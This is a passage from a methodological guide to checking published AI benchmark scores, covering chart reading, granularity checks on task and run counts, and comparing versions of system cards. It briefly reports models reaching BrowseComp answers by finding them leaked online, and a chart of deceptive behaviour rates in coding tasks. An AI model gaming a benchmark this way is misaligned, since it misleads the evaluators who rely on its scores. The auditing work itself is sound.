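Knowing the number of tasks can make a reading more exact, because a model can only pass a whole number of them. With 89 tasks and one run, possible scores are 100/89 ≈ 1.12 points apart. The reading of 68.5% has an error of up to 0.33 points, so the true score is between 68.17% and 68.83%. The only possible score in that range is 61 out of 89, or 68.54%. The reader can replace the measurement with that value and record it as inferred.

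With 500 tasks, possible scores are 0.2 points apart, and four of them (68.2%, 68.4%, 68.6% and 68.8%) fit the same reading. Choosing the nearest would be a guess, so the record should keep the range. Snapping a reading to the nearest possible score is safe when the gap between possible scores is more than twice the reading error. With an error of 0.33 points, this requires fewer than about 150 attempts in total. With 500 tasks, it requires the full 100-point axis to be more than 2,000 pixels tall.

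Snapping depends on the number of attempts, so more runs make it harder. If the developer averaged five runs over the 89 tasks, there were 445 attempts and three scores fit the reading. A reader who wrongly assumed a single run would still get 68.54% and be too confident in it. If the grader gives partial credit, snapping is impossible unless the reader knows what fractions of a point it could award.

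### How accurate manual readings are

The best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers who combine the results of many trials often have only a graph to work from. In one experiment that Puljak describes, two people read values from published trials, first by eye and then with a free program called Plot Digitizer. The researchers got the true values from the trials' authors. The program cut the time by 47% and raised agreement with the true values from 66% to 75% for one reader and from 69% to 73% for the other. With either method, the two readers agreed with each other only about half the time. These figures show that software helps, but not how large a typical error is, because the presentation doesn't say how close two values had to be to count as agreeing.

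*Contextualizing the biological relevance of standardized high‐resolution respirometry to assess mitochondrial function* compared 80 WebPlotDigitizer readings of graphs from the same group's earlier papers with the original data. The average error was 0.85% of the true value. For a score of 68.5%, that would be about 0.6 points, nearly twice the two-pixel limit in the example above. Small or blurred figures may explain part of the difference, but it suggests that pixel arithmetic alone underestimates the error.

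Cramond, O'Mara-Eves and colleagues (2019), in *The development and evaluation of an online application*, had ten people read 23 graphs made from invented data, so every true value was known. A customised version of WebPlotDigitizer was substantially more accurate than their usual methods, which included on-screen rulers, and about six minutes faster per graph. The study was small, and its design could show only that the tool was no worse. A single reader can do a similar test by plotting a few invented scores in the style of the developer's chart, reading them back and measuring the error.

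Larger errors come from reading the wrong part of a chart. When Turner and colleagues gave four people 43 graphs to read, the readers sometimes missed points or took them from the wrong series. These mistakes made no important difference to the calculated trends, because each trend was based on many points. A benchmark score is usually read from one bar, so picking the wrong colour from the legend gives the wrong score.

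This is the main reason to have two people take readings separately. Cochrane requires separate readings for outcome data in its reviews, and cites a study in which two independent readers made fewer errors than one reader whose work a second person checked. Each reader should calibrate the axes independently, because an error in a shared calibration would affect both sets of readings.

The two sets of readings also give an estimate of the reading error. *The Predictive Validity of Individualised Load–Velocity Relationships for Predicting 1RM*, a review of strength-training studies, divides the standard deviation of the differences between readers by √2, because each difference includes both readers' errors. Suppose two readers measure six bars and differ by 0.2, −0.1, 0.3, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.3 points. The standard deviation is 0.24, so the typical error of one reading is 0.17 points, or one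 pixel in the earlier example.

This method can't detect a mistake both readers made. A cautious entry therefore gives the average of the two readings, with a margin of twice the typical error or two pixels, whichever is larger. Here both come to about 0.33 points, so the entry would be "68.5 ± 0.3, measured from chart".

### Vision models as chart readers

Asking an AI model to turn a chart into a table is much faster, and the result looks convincing. *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* (He, Peng et al., 2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a table with the right rows and columns for 97% of 200 charts, but the numbers were less reliable. On 50 charts drawn both with and without printed values, its average error was below 2% with the values and above 7% without them. On a larger set of unlabelled bar charts, the average error was 3.8% of the tallest bar for Gemini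 2.5 Flash and 13.9% for GPT-4o. If the tallest bar is 90%, a 3.8% error is 3.4 points, about ten times the two-pixel limit.

Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones do better. *PlotPick* (Carstensen, 2026) tested nine models, six of them on 529 computer-generated charts, mostly horizontal bar charts. The score combines the share of true values a model found with the share of its reported values that were right. When a value could be up to 5% off, Gemini 3 Flash scored 89.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.0%. With a limit of 1%, they fell to 82.8% and 74.8%, and GPT-5.4 mini fell from 74.0% to 53.3%. For a benchmark score of 70%, even the stricter limit accepts anything from 69.3% to 70.7%. The scoring also gave full credit for values assigned to the wrong series. Carstensen didn't test the strongest models of late 2026, which may be more accurate.

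Conventional image-analysis software has similar limits. *A computer vision-based approach for automatically extracting data* (Cardaras, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared an automatic system with two people using WebPlotDigitizer on bar charts from medical papers. The system found 79% of the bars, and 49% of the values it extracted were within 1% of the human readings. Many of the worst errors came from misread digits, and dense gridlines tended to hide bars.

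Asking a model to read the same chart several times helps somewhat. In *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction*, Berkane, Wang and Majumder (2026) had the same model extract a chart's data repeatedly and took the median for each value, which improved accuracy by up to a relative 23%. Taking the median reduces random errors, but doesn't remove an error the model makes every time. For now, a vision model seems most useful for copying printed labels, finding the numbers behind a web chart, as Claude did for Willison, or checking a manual reading for gross mistakes. It shouldn't replace either of the two human readers for any point that matters.

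### When a bar and its label disagree

All these methods assume that the developer drew the chart correctly. But two charts in OpenAI's launch presentation for GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 were wrong, in opposite ways.

The first chart compared scores on SWE-bench Verified. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* reports that the labels gave 74.9% for GPT-5, 69.1% for the older model o3 and 30.8% for GPT-4o, but the bars for o3 and GPT-4o were the same height. A second GPT-5 score, 52.8%, had a taller bar than o3's 69.1%, according to FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025). Landymore (2025), in *GPT-5 Launch Demo Plagued With Catastrophically Dumb Errors*, puts it at nearly twice as tall. Here the labels were right. OpenAI later corrected the bar heights, and the text of its *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) also gives 74.9%. Someone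 who measured the bars and calibrated them to GPT-4o's label would have read o3's score as 30.8%.

The second chart showed how often the models behaved deceptively in coding tasks. GPT-5's bar was labeled 50.0% and o3's 47.4%, yet PC Gamer describes o3's bar as roughly three times as tall. This time the label was wrong. If o3's bar and label were both correct, GPT-5's bar would represent about 16%, and OpenAI's corrected chart gives 16.5%. A reader who copied the original label would have recorded about three times the correct rate for GPT-5 and ranked it as more deceptive than o3. Another pair of bars on the same slide, for questions about missing images, matched their labels of 9% and 86.7%, so checking one pair of bars on a slide isn't enough to establish that the others are correct.

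Checking for such errors takes a minute. If the axis starts at zero, the ratio of a bar's height in pixels to its label should be the same for every bar. In the SWE-bench chart, that ratio was more than twice as large for GPT-4o as for o3. If the axis is truncated, the reader can calculate each bar's value with the calibration formula and compare it with the label.

When a bar and its label disagree, the mismatch doesn't show which is wrong. Averaging the two would produce a number that nobody measured. The reader needs a third source, such as the text, a table or a corrected chart, and should record which version of the chart each value came from. PC Gamer, for example, found the original video still online after OpenAI had fixed the charts on its website. If no third source settles which value is right, the reader should record both and mark the score as disputed.

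## Inferring task and run counts from rounded percentages

A model can only pass a whole number of tasks, so a reader who knows the task count can refine a score measured from a chart and check a printed one. If no whole number of passes would round to the printed percentage, the reader has assumed the wrong number of tasks or runs, or some other assumption about the score is wrong. This granularity check can often narrow down a run count that the developer left out, and it occasionally exposes a mistake in the document.

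### Origins in psychology

*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) introduced the check for psychology papers. GRIM stands for granularity-related inconsistency of means. Psychologists often ask people to rate something from 1 to 7 and then report the average. If 28 people answer, their ratings add up to a whole number, so the average has to be a whole number divided by 28. An average of 5.19 is impossible, because a total of 145 gives 5.18 and 146 gives 5.21.

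Brown and Heathers collected 260 articles from three leading journals and could test 71 of them. Of these, 36 contained at least one impossible average. They asked for the data behind the 21 articles with the more serious problems, received enough to check nine, and found reporting errors in all nine.

The method also works for percentages. A percentage with one decimal place is a fraction with three decimal places, so it can be tested for samples of up to 1,000, as Brown and Heathers point out. They give 29.1% of 847 people as an impossible result, because 246 people is 29.0% and 247 is 29.2%.

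In *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, Fazekas and Kovács (2023) developed a test similar to GRIM for machine learning programs that sort items into two classes, such as diseased and healthy. Papers on these programs usually report several scores, including accuracy (the share of all items sorted correctly) and sensitivity (the share of positive items that the program found). These scores all depend on the same few counts, so the test checks whether any set of whole-number counts would produce every reported score. The test uses only arithmetic, not probability, so if no such counts exist, either a score or the assumed test set must be wrong.

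Fazekas and Kovács studied a problem similar to that of excluded tasks, in software that traces blood vessels in photographs of the retina. Many papers used the same 20 test images. About 30% of the pixels lie outside the circular view of the retina, where there are obviously no vessels. Some researchers counted those pixels, which raised their accuracy, and others didn't, and the papers usually failed to mention which. Fazekas and Kovács tested scores from 100 papers against both possibilities. About 30% of the scores fitted neither. Each of the others fitted only one, so Fazekas and Kovács could tell which pixels the researchers had counted, convert the scores to a common basis, and rank the methods again.

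Software exists for both kinds of test, though a spreadsheet is enough for most benchmark scores. *mlscorecheck* (2023) describes a free package with 17 test functions for machine-learning scores, and scrutiny's *GRIM* explains how to run the original test on averages or percentages in R.

### The check in five steps

A score v is possible with n tasks and R runs only if some whole number c makes 100c/(nR) round to v. To test this:

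1. Multiply n by R to get the total number of attempts.
2. Multiply that total by v/100 and round to the nearest whole number. This is c.
3. Calculate 100c/(nR) and round it to the same number of decimals as the printed score.
4. If the result equals v, the score is possible. If not, it is impossible with that n and R.
5. Repeat for R = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and for every other score that probably came from the same set-up.

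Only the nearest whole number needs testing, since any other would give a percentage further from v. Software differs in how it rounds a value that falls exactly halfway, such as 52.05, so it is safest to accept either result, as Brown and Heathers did.

A failure rules out that combination of tasks and runs, as long as the grader marks each attempt right or wrong and every attempt counts equally. A pass is much less informative, because other combinations could usually have produced the score too. For example, any score that is possible with two runs is also possible with four or six.

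### OpenAI's 477 tasks

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives SWE-bench Verified scores for seven models. OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 tasks because they did not run on its systems, so n is 477, but the post doesn't give the number of runs. The table below shows what a single run could have produced and, for two runs, how many passes out of 954 attempts would match each reported score.

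| Model | Printed score | Nearest scores from one run | Passes in two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.9% | 74.8% (357) or 75.1% (358) | 715 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71.0% | 70.9% (338) or 71.1% (339) | 677 |
| GPT-5 nano | 54.7% | 54.7% (261) | 522 |
| o3 | 69.1% | 69.0% (329) or 69.2% (330) | 659 |
| o4-mini | 68.1% | 68.1% (325) | 650 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.6% | 54.5% (260) or 54.7% (261) | 521 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23.6% | 23.5% (112) or 23.7% (113) | 225 |

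Five of the seven scores are impossible with a single run of 477 attempts, but all seven are possible with two runs. The scores for GPT-5 nano and o4-mini are possible with one run, but that is weak evidence that OpenAI treated those models differently. Nearly half of all one-decimal percentages are possible with 477 attempts, so a couple of the seven scores would probably fit one run by chance.

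The conclusion about GPT-5 holds even if 477 is the wrong task count, because a single run can't produce 74.9% with any of the other counts listed in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, uses 484 tasks. Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models. The list is also a good starting point when a developer reports a SWE-bench score without the task count.

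The table suggests at least two runs, but it is poor evidence for exactly two. About 95% of one-decimal percentages are possible with 954 attempts, so seven unrelated percentages would all be possible about 72% of the time.

OpenAI's system cards suggest that GPT-5 made four attempts at each task. The *o3-mini system card*, from January 2025, describes averaging over four attempts per task on a fixed set of 477 tasks, and the *o3 and o4-mini system card* and the *GPT-5 system card* repeat the description. But the GPT-5 card adds that the 74.9% in the launch post came from a test with a different verbosity setting, which controls the length of the model's answers, so four attempts per task is only probable for that score. In the disclosure record, the attempts field for GPT-5's 74.9% should therefore read "at least 2, probably 4" and be marked "inferred". With four attempts per task, GPT-5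 would have passed 1,429 or 1,430 of 1,908 attempts.

OpenAI's launch post for GPT-4.1 also reports that the model's 54.6% becomes 52.1% if the omitted tasks count as failures. One run of 500 tasks can give 52.0% or 52.2% but not 52.1%, while 521 passes in two runs fit both reported figures. However, the second figure may contain no new information, because multiplying the rounded 54.6% by 477/500 also gives 52.1%, whatever the number of runs.

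These scores are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI has stopped using the benchmark, as *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains. But anyone measuring progress since 2025 still has to compare these scores with newer ones.

### Terminal-Bench and its five runs

The check is sharper on a small benchmark. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, and Anthropic reports 59.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Here are the nearest scores that each number of runs could produce:

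| Runs | Attempts | Nearest possible scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 58.4% or 59.6% |
| 2 | 178 | 59.0% or 59.6% |
| 3 | 267 | 58.8% or 59.2% |
| 4 | 356 | 59.0% or 59.3% |
| 5 | 445 | 59.1% |

Five is the smallest number of runs that fits the reported score, and Anthropic states the same number in the card. The model passed 263 of 445 attempts, since 262 would round to 58.9% and 264 to 59.3%. If Anthropic had not given the number of runs, a reader could have concluded only that there were at least five, because seven runs would also fit the score, though six would not.

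The statement about five runs comes straight after Sonnet 4.6's score, so it may not apply to the other models in the same row of the main table. Their scores are 65.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, 59.8% for Claude Opus 4.5, 51.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro and 64.7% for GPT-5.2. All five scores are possible with 445 attempts. Fewer than half of one-decimal percentages are, so five unrelated numbers would all be possible only about 2% of the time. It is therefore reasonable to infer five runs for the whole row, except that Gemini's 56.2% is also 50 out of 89 and could have come from a single run.

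### BrowseComp and a missing run count

The useful results in the OpenAI and Terminal-Bench examples were failures, but a pass can also be useful if passes are rare enough. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, and the Sonnet 4.6 card's section on the benchmark gives no run count. Each score Anthropic originally reported could come from one run: 74.72% for a single agent (946 correct answers), 82.62% for a team of agents (1,046), and 64.69% and 69.67% for a single agent with smaller token limits (819 and 882). The 74.01% that later replaced the 74.72% could also come from one run, with 937 correct answers.

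Only about 12.7% of two-decimal percentages are possible with 1,266 attempts. If there were many runs, the last digits would be close to random, and the probability that all four original scores fit a single run would be 0.127⁴, or about 0.0003. The BrowseComp scores therefore almost certainly do not follow the card's default of ten trials, although their section doesn't mention an exception.

Two runs are harder to rule out. Half of the scores that two runs can produce are also possible with one, so four two-run averages would all look like single runs about one time in 16. For three-run averages, the chance is about one in 81. A single run is still the best explanation, particularly since a test that allows up to ten million tokens per question is expensive to repeat, so the record should read "1, inferred".

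The probability of 0.0003 is valid because the task count was known and there was an obvious number of runs to test. A reader who tried dozens of combinations of n and R until one fitted would find matches by chance much more often, so a probability calculated for a single test would not apply.

OpenRCA, a benchmark of software failures, is a weaker case of the same kind. It has 335 cases, and Anthropic averaged three runs for each of its own models. The scores for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro came from the OpenRCA team, and the card doesn't give their run counts. Both scores could come from a single run (19.4% is 65 cases and 12.5% is 42), whereas three of Anthropic's five scores could not. But about a third of one-decimal percentages fit 335 attempts, so there is an 11% chance that two unrelated scores would both fit. This evidence justifies only a note beside the entry.

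### When the check loses power

A percentage printed to one decimal place can take about 1,000 values. With more than about 1,000 attempts, the possible scores are less than 0.1 points apart, so every printed value matches a possible score after rounding. The limit is about 10,000 attempts for two decimals and 100 for whole percentages. Below the limit, the share of printable values that match a possible score is roughly the number of attempts divided by the limit.

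| Test | Attempts | Pass with one decimal | Pass with two decimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 1 run | 89 | 9% | 0.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 5 runs | 445 | 45% | 4% |
| SWE-bench, 477 tasks, 1 run | 477 | 48% | 5% |
| SWE-bench, 477 tasks, 2 runs | 954 | 95% | 10% |
| BrowseComp, 1 run | 1,266 | all | 13% |
| SWE-bench, 500 tasks, 10 runs | 5,000 | all | 50% |
| BrowseComp, 10 runs | 12,660 | all | all |

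The BrowseComp inference was possible because the score had a second decimal. CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark of 1,507 tasks, is only slightly larger than BrowseComp, but Anthropic reports Sonnet 4.6's score to one decimal, as 65.2%. That is too coarse to check the card's statement that the model tried each task once.

Sonnet 4.6's SWE-bench score is also too coarsely rounded to show whether it came from 10 runs or 25, because either could give 79.6%. A second decimal might have helped. Possible scores from 10 runs are exactly 0.02 points apart, so a printed score of 79.61% would have ruled out 10 runs.

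When a benchmark has fewer tasks, its rounded scores can rule out larger run counts. The mathematics contest AIME had 30 problems across its two papers in 2025, so one run can give 93.3% or 96.7%, but nothing in between. OpenAI reports 94.6% for GPT-5, which needs at least eight runs. If the seven models in that row of OpenAI's table all had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits every score is 27. The run counts may differ, since OpenAI could have copied the older models' scores from earlier tests, but the row clearly isn't based on just one or two runs.

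Testing several scores together also restores some power to detect errors. Brown and Heathers give the example of six mistyped averages from a sample of 75 people. Each has a 75% chance of passing, but the chance that all six pass is only 17.8%.

The limits depend on how many decimals the developer calculated, which isn't always how many it printed. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists scores of 97.00%, 96.40% and 96.20% for the top three models as of September 2026, when the firm retired the benchmark. These are exactly 485, 482 and 481 tasks out of 500, as a single run would produce. If Vals AI calculated both decimals, the chance of three such matches by coincidence is about 1 in 8,000. If its software rounded to one decimal and then added a zero, the chance is 1 in 8. Vals AI probably calculated both decimals, because it has published scores such as 60.05% on its finance benchmark, but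 a reader who sees only scores ending in zero should use the 1 in 8 figure.

A table that prints 71% next to 74.9% has probably dropped the zero from 71.0%. Treating that 71% as rounded to the nearest whole percent would make the check far too lenient.

### Innocent reasons for a failure

A failed check usually has a mundane explanation. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) collects cases in which critics of psychology papers wrongly called a number impossible. In one dispute over whether men can smell sexual arousal in women, a critic assumed that each participant had given one rating. The researchers replied that the score combined two or three ratings per smell, which allowed finer averages, and some of the "impossible" values turned out to be possible.

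Partial credit has the same effect. If a grader can award quarter points, the smallest change in the score is a quarter of a task, so the reader should multiply the number of attempts by four before running the check. If the grader can award any fraction, as when it measures how closely the model's text matches the correct text, the check does not apply.

Inferring counts this way also fails when a score is a weighted average. Suppose a model passes 12 of 20 tasks in one group and 7 of 10 in another. It has passed 19 of 30 tasks, or 63.3%. But if the developer averages the group scores of 60% and 70%, it will report 65%, which no whole number of passes out of 30 can produce. Anthropic's overall scores on its 42-language test are averages of this kind, and its MMMU-Pro scores average two formats of the questions. Fazekas and Kovács found that researchers within a single field used both ways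 of averaging, often without saying which, and recommend testing both before calling a score inconsistent. Testing both on a benchmark requires knowing the number of tasks in each group.

When a lab drops attempts, the denominator can vary from task to task. For models before o3-mini, OpenAI gave each model five tries at a SWE-bench task and averaged only the tries that produced a non-empty patch (a proposed change to the code). If three tries produced patches and two of those worked, the model scored 2/3 on that task instead of 2/5. Each task's denominator could therefore be anything from one to five, and the average across tasks can take so many values that any one-decimal score is possible. Dropping empty patches also raises the score, since they would otherwise count as failures. The denominator is also unknown for Anthropic's multilingual scores, which leave out invalid responses.

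Rounding twice can change the last digit. GPT-5's 715 passes in the two-run case come to 74.948%, which rounds to 74.9%. Rounding first to 74.95% and then to one decimal gives 75.0%. Brown and Heathers found this error in one of their nine data sets, where 8.4448 had been rounded to 8.445 and then to 8.45.

Some software truncates extra digits instead of rounding. To allow for this, Fazekas and Kovács suggest accepting any true value within a full unit of the last printed digit, instead of half a unit. A reader can also check whether a whole table was consistently rounded down or up. Under either assumption, OpenAI's SWE-bench scores still can't all come from single runs. If OpenAI had always rounded down, 74.9% and 54.6% would be impossible, and if it had always rounded up, five of the seven scores would be.

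In psychology, impossible averages most often came from a wrong sample size. In six of the nine data sets that Brown and Heathers examined, at least some of them arose because the average covered fewer or more people than the article implied, often after the researchers had excluded participants or lost some answers. Similarly, a developer may exclude tasks from a benchmark and forget to mention it. If a score is impossible with the full task count and the developer says it made only one run, the next step is to try smaller task counts.

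Several of these explanations could account for the AIME score in the Sonnet 4.6 card. Anthropic reports 95.6%, averaged over ten trials. Ten runs of 30 problems make 300 attempts, of which 286 correct would give 95.3% and 287 would give 95.7%, so no count rounds to 95.6%. Anthropic may have truncated 95.67% instead of rounding it. It may have dropped a couple of attempts, since 285 out of 298 is 95.6%. Or the stated number of trials may be wrong, since three, six or nine would all fit. The card gives no reason to prefer one explanation, and the difference is at most a tenth of a point. The record should keep "10, stated" and add that the score is inconsistent with ten complete runs and ordinary rounding.

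## Comparing versions of the same document

A developer may correct a system card for weeks after publishing it, so a reader with only one copy may be using a score the developer has since withdrawn. Comparing versions also gives the size of a correction, which can show how many tasks changed and whether the developer's explanation is consistent with it.

### Saving and comparing the files

The date on the cover doesn't identify a version. Anthropic changed two scores in its Sonnet 4.6 card on 6 March 2026 but left the original date, 17 February, on the cover. A reader should therefore keep a dated copy and calculate its hash, a short code derived from the file's contents by a standard method such as SHA-256. A later download will have the same hash if the file is unchanged, but even a changed comma will produce a different one. Web pages can load with different menus or scripts each time,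 so it works better to save the text and hash that. The Internet Archive often has copies of versions the reader missed.

The next step is to convert both files to plain text and run a program that lists the lines that differ. Many of the differences will be trivial. In June 2026, Anthropic changed the spelling in its Fable 5 card to American English, so a full comparison would list every line where "behaviour" became "behavior". Checking the lines that contain numbers first makes the scores faster to find. Matching passages by section instead of by page also helps, because page numbers can change. When Anthropic added a changelog page to the Sonnet 4.6 card, the main results table moved from page 14 to page 15.

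Comparing text misses changes to charts stored as images, so the reader also needs to look at the figures side by side. The first version of Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 charted scores on the public test set of ARC-AGI-1, an older set of visual puzzles. Anthropic replaced these scores with ones from a semi-private set. It also corrected its description of the training data, which had included the public test puzzles as well as the public training ones. The original chart therefore showed scores on puzzles that Anthropic had used in training.

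The next step is to read the changelog. Some entries don't change a score but do change what it can be compared with. Anthropic replaced "OSWorld" with "OSWorld-Verified" throughout its Opus 4.6 card, and in the Opus 4.8 card it changed one test's stated token limit from one million to unlimited. The day after publishing its Claude Mythos Preview card, Anthropic renamed its internal version of a capability index called ECI to distinguish it from the public leaderboard. Other entries are too vague to use without the old file. For example, the Fable 5 changelog lists "a minor error" in the description of a figure without specifying the error.

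Any remaining differences are changes that the changelog doesn't mention. The reader should record these separately, along with both versions of the passage.

### The BrowseComp correction in question counts

The 6 March changelog for Sonnet 4.6 gives enough detail to check the revision. Anthropic lowered two BrowseComp scores because it had improved its method for detecting answers that a model reached in an unintended way, such as by finding them leaked online. It made the same correction to the Opus 4.6 card that day. In a single run of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, each of these scores matches only one whole number of correct answers.

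| Model and set-up | Old score | New score | Questions lost | Loss according to the changelog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, single agent | 74.72% (946) | 74.01% (937) | 9 | 9 |
| Sonnet 4.6, team of agents | 82.62% (1,046) | 82.07% (1,039) | 7 | 6 |
| Opus 4.6, single agent | 83.97% (1,063) | 83.73% (1,060) | 3 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6, team of agents | 86.81% (1,099) | 86.57% (1,096) | 3 | 3 |

The February version of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 card confirms both of the model's old scores. The first version of the Opus 4.6 card gives 86.8% for the team, which also fits.

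For the single agents, Anthropic marked the newly flagged answers as wrong, and the drops in score match the number of flagged answers exactly. This supports the earlier inference that the BrowseComp scores come from one run. If Sonnet 4.6's score had been an average of two runs, marking nine answers wrong would have lowered it by 0.36 points, but it fell by 0.71.

For the teams, Anthropic blocked the leaked sources and reran the flagged questions. It flagged 11 questions for the Sonnet 4.6 team, which still answered five of them correctly on the rerun. Losing the other six would leave 1,040 correct answers, or 82.15%. The printed score is 82.07%, which is one correct answer lower, and the changelog doesn't explain the difference.

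The gap would remain even if Anthropic had already counted some of the 11 flagged answers as wrong, because fewer than 11 would then have been correct before the rerun and the loss would be less than six. A loss of seven requires either a mistake in one of the published numbers or a change to a question outside the 11. Anthropic may have flagged 12 questions, or the team may have kept only four. The rest of the card doesn't resolve the discrepancy. Anthropic changed the team's stated lead over the single agent from 7.9 to 8.1 points, but 8.1 fits both 82.07% and 82.15%.

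The changelog links to a blog post about the correction, which may explain the seventh lost answer. Item-level results for both versions would identify the question. Until one of these sources settles the matter, the record should give the score as 82.07% and note that the changelog accounts for six of the seven lost answers. One question changes the score by only 0.08 points, too little to affect any sensible comparison.

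### Comparing corrected and uncorrected scores

The way Anthropic corrected the scores matters more than the missing question. Anthropic marked all of a single agent's flagged answers wrong but let a team try its flagged questions again. In the Sonnet 4.6 card, the team's lead appears to have grown from 7.9 points to 8.1. If all 11 of the team's flagged answers had been marked wrong, it would have had 1,035 correct answers and a lead of 7.7 points. For Opus 4.6, the same adjustment reduces the team's lead from 2.8 points to 2.2.

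Anthropic rechecked only the best single-agent set-up for each model. Sonnet 4.6's scores with smaller token limits, 64.69% and 69.67%, are the same in both versions of its card. In the February version, raising the limit from three million tokens to ten million appeared to add 64 correct answers, or 5.1 points. In the March version, the gain fell to 55 answers, or 4.3 points, only because Anthropic had removed leaked answers from the ten-million-token score. If the three-million-token run contained between zero and nine undetected leaks, the real gain was between 4.3 and 5.1 points. The lower end seems more likely, since a longer search gives the model more chances to find a leaked answer.

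Comparisons between models have the same problem. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 both have rechecked scores, so their 9.7-point difference is a fair comparison. The changelog lists no such check for Opus 4.5, which appears in the same chart. Rechecking lowered the two newer models' scores by 0.7 and 0.2 points, so comparing either of them with an unchecked model may be biased against the checked one by roughly that much. This bias could account for a lead of half a point, but not one of several points.

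### Changes missing from the changelog

Two of the changes missing from the Sonnet 4.6 card's changelog follow directly from the listed ones. Anthropic updated the ten-million-token score in a second passage and recalculated the team's lead. In a third unlisted change, Anthropic had removed a February footnote by March. The footnote explained that the team's 82.62% counted 12 leaked answers as wrong, and that the score would be 83.57% if they were allowed. This is correct, since adding 12 to 1,046 gives 1,058, or 83.57%.

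Anthropic may have considered the footnote out of date once it had found more leaks, but 83.57% was still a valid score for the original run with every leaked answer allowed. With the February copy, a reader can work out that the treatment of leaks makes a difference of 1.5 points, which the March version alone doesn't show.

Errors can also remain after several rounds of correction. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic reports DeepSearchQA scores of 92.5% for a team of agents and 91.3% for the best single agent, and calls this an improvement of 1.4 points. The difference is 1.2 points, or at most 1.3 allowing for rounding. The mistake appears in the first version and remains after four dated sets of changes. One of the numbers may be left over from a draft.

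Most of the examples here come from Anthropic because its detailed changelogs make its mistakes easier to find. These examples are not evidence that Anthropic edits its documents more often, or makes more errors, than Google or xAI. The same procedure works on any developer's documents, but without a changelog, a saved copy may be the only evidence of an edit.

### The same model in later documents

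Developers usually print their older models' scores next to a new model's, which gives the reader another version of the older scores to compare. All Things How, a technology website, lists scores from the Opus 4.7 card, including 83.7% for Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp. This is the corrected score, since the original would round to 84.0%. The website also lists 74.0% for Opus 4.6 on LAB-Bench FigQA, a test of reading figures from biology papers, but the Opus 4.6 card reports 58.0% without tools and 78.3% with an image-cropping tool. The test conditions may have changed, or the website may have copied the wrong number, so it is worth checking the Opus 4.7 card before recording 74.0%.

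Small score changes across several models can also suggest that a test has changed. On Anthropic's standard test of refusing harmful requests, four older models score slightly lower in the Sonnet 4.6 card than in the Opus 4.6 card published earlier that month. Opus 4.6 fell from 99.64% to 99.63%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 98.70% to 98.62%. On a harder version of the test, all four models' overall scores are identical in the two cards. Anthropic attributes such differences to "routine evaluation updates", which fits the pattern, because rerunning the same test would probably have raised some scores and lowered others. Sonnet 4.6 should therefore be compared with the older models' scores in its own card, which are more likely to come from the same set of requests.

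OpenAI has explained two changes in its reported scores. Its GPT-5 page for developers notes that the scores on Humanity's Last Exam differ slightly from those in an earlier post because the earlier tests used a former version of the benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI reported 74.9% for GPT-5 in August 2025, but Neowin's *OpenAI releases GPT‑5-Codex, a new GPT-5 model optimized for agentic coding* gives the model's score as 72.8% in September. *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) explains that OpenAI had switched from 477 tasks to all 500 in between. A reader who missed that note might think the model had become worse.

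### Explaining an inconsistency

Two passages can also conflict without affecting a score. The GPT-5 page describes the 23 omitted SWE-bench tasks in one place as problems whose solutions "did not reliably pass" on OpenAI's systems, and in another as problems that "could not run" there. Taken literally, the first means that the tests run but sometimes reject a correct solution, and the second means that they produce no result. Epoch AI reports typical causes of such failures from its own testing, including tests that need internet access and incompatible software versions. Faults like these could fit either description, so loose wording could explain the conflict. OpenAI lists the 23 tasks by name, so the reader knows exactly which ones it left out.

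When a single number differs slightly between passages or versions, a typing error is usually the first explanation to consider, because it requires only one slip. A correct value elsewhere in the document, or one the reader can calculate, is evidence of such an error. For example, the GPT-5 page gives 256 × 1,024 as 262,114 instead of 262,144. If several models' scores on one benchmark change together, it is more likely that the benchmark was updated, which its release notes or version number can confirm.

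The next most likely cause is re-grading, which changes the marks on existing answers, so the difference should equal a whole number of tasks, as with the nine BrowseComp answers. A changed scoring rule is probably the least common cause of a small discrepancy, but it can affect many tasks at once. On GraphWalks, a test of tracing links through a large network, the published formula gave no credit when the correct answer was an empty list, even if the model answered correctly. Anthropic gave full credit for those correct answers. The formula itself is the evidence for a changed rule, and anyone with the models' original answers can apply both rules and compare the results. A changed rule or task set is a more likely cause when the difference is large.

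None of these explanations involves an intention to mislead. An inconsistency shows that at least one number or description is wrong or incomplete, but not why. In the case of the missing BrowseComp question, the printed score is lower than the changelog implies, whereas someone trying to make the model look better would want a higher one. Anthropic also removed a footnote containing a higher score than the one it kept.

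A consistent pattern would be better evidence than any single case. If errors were equally likely to help or hurt a developer, five in a row in its favour would happen by chance about 3% of the time. That calculation works only if the reader counts every error found, including the unfavourable ones. Even then, the pattern could have an innocent cause, because people tend to check disappointing results more carefully than pleasing ones. The method of checking can also create a pattern. All four BrowseComp corrections lowered a score, but they came from searching for leaked answers among those marked correct, which could hardly have raised a score.

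## Restoring excluded tasks to the denominator

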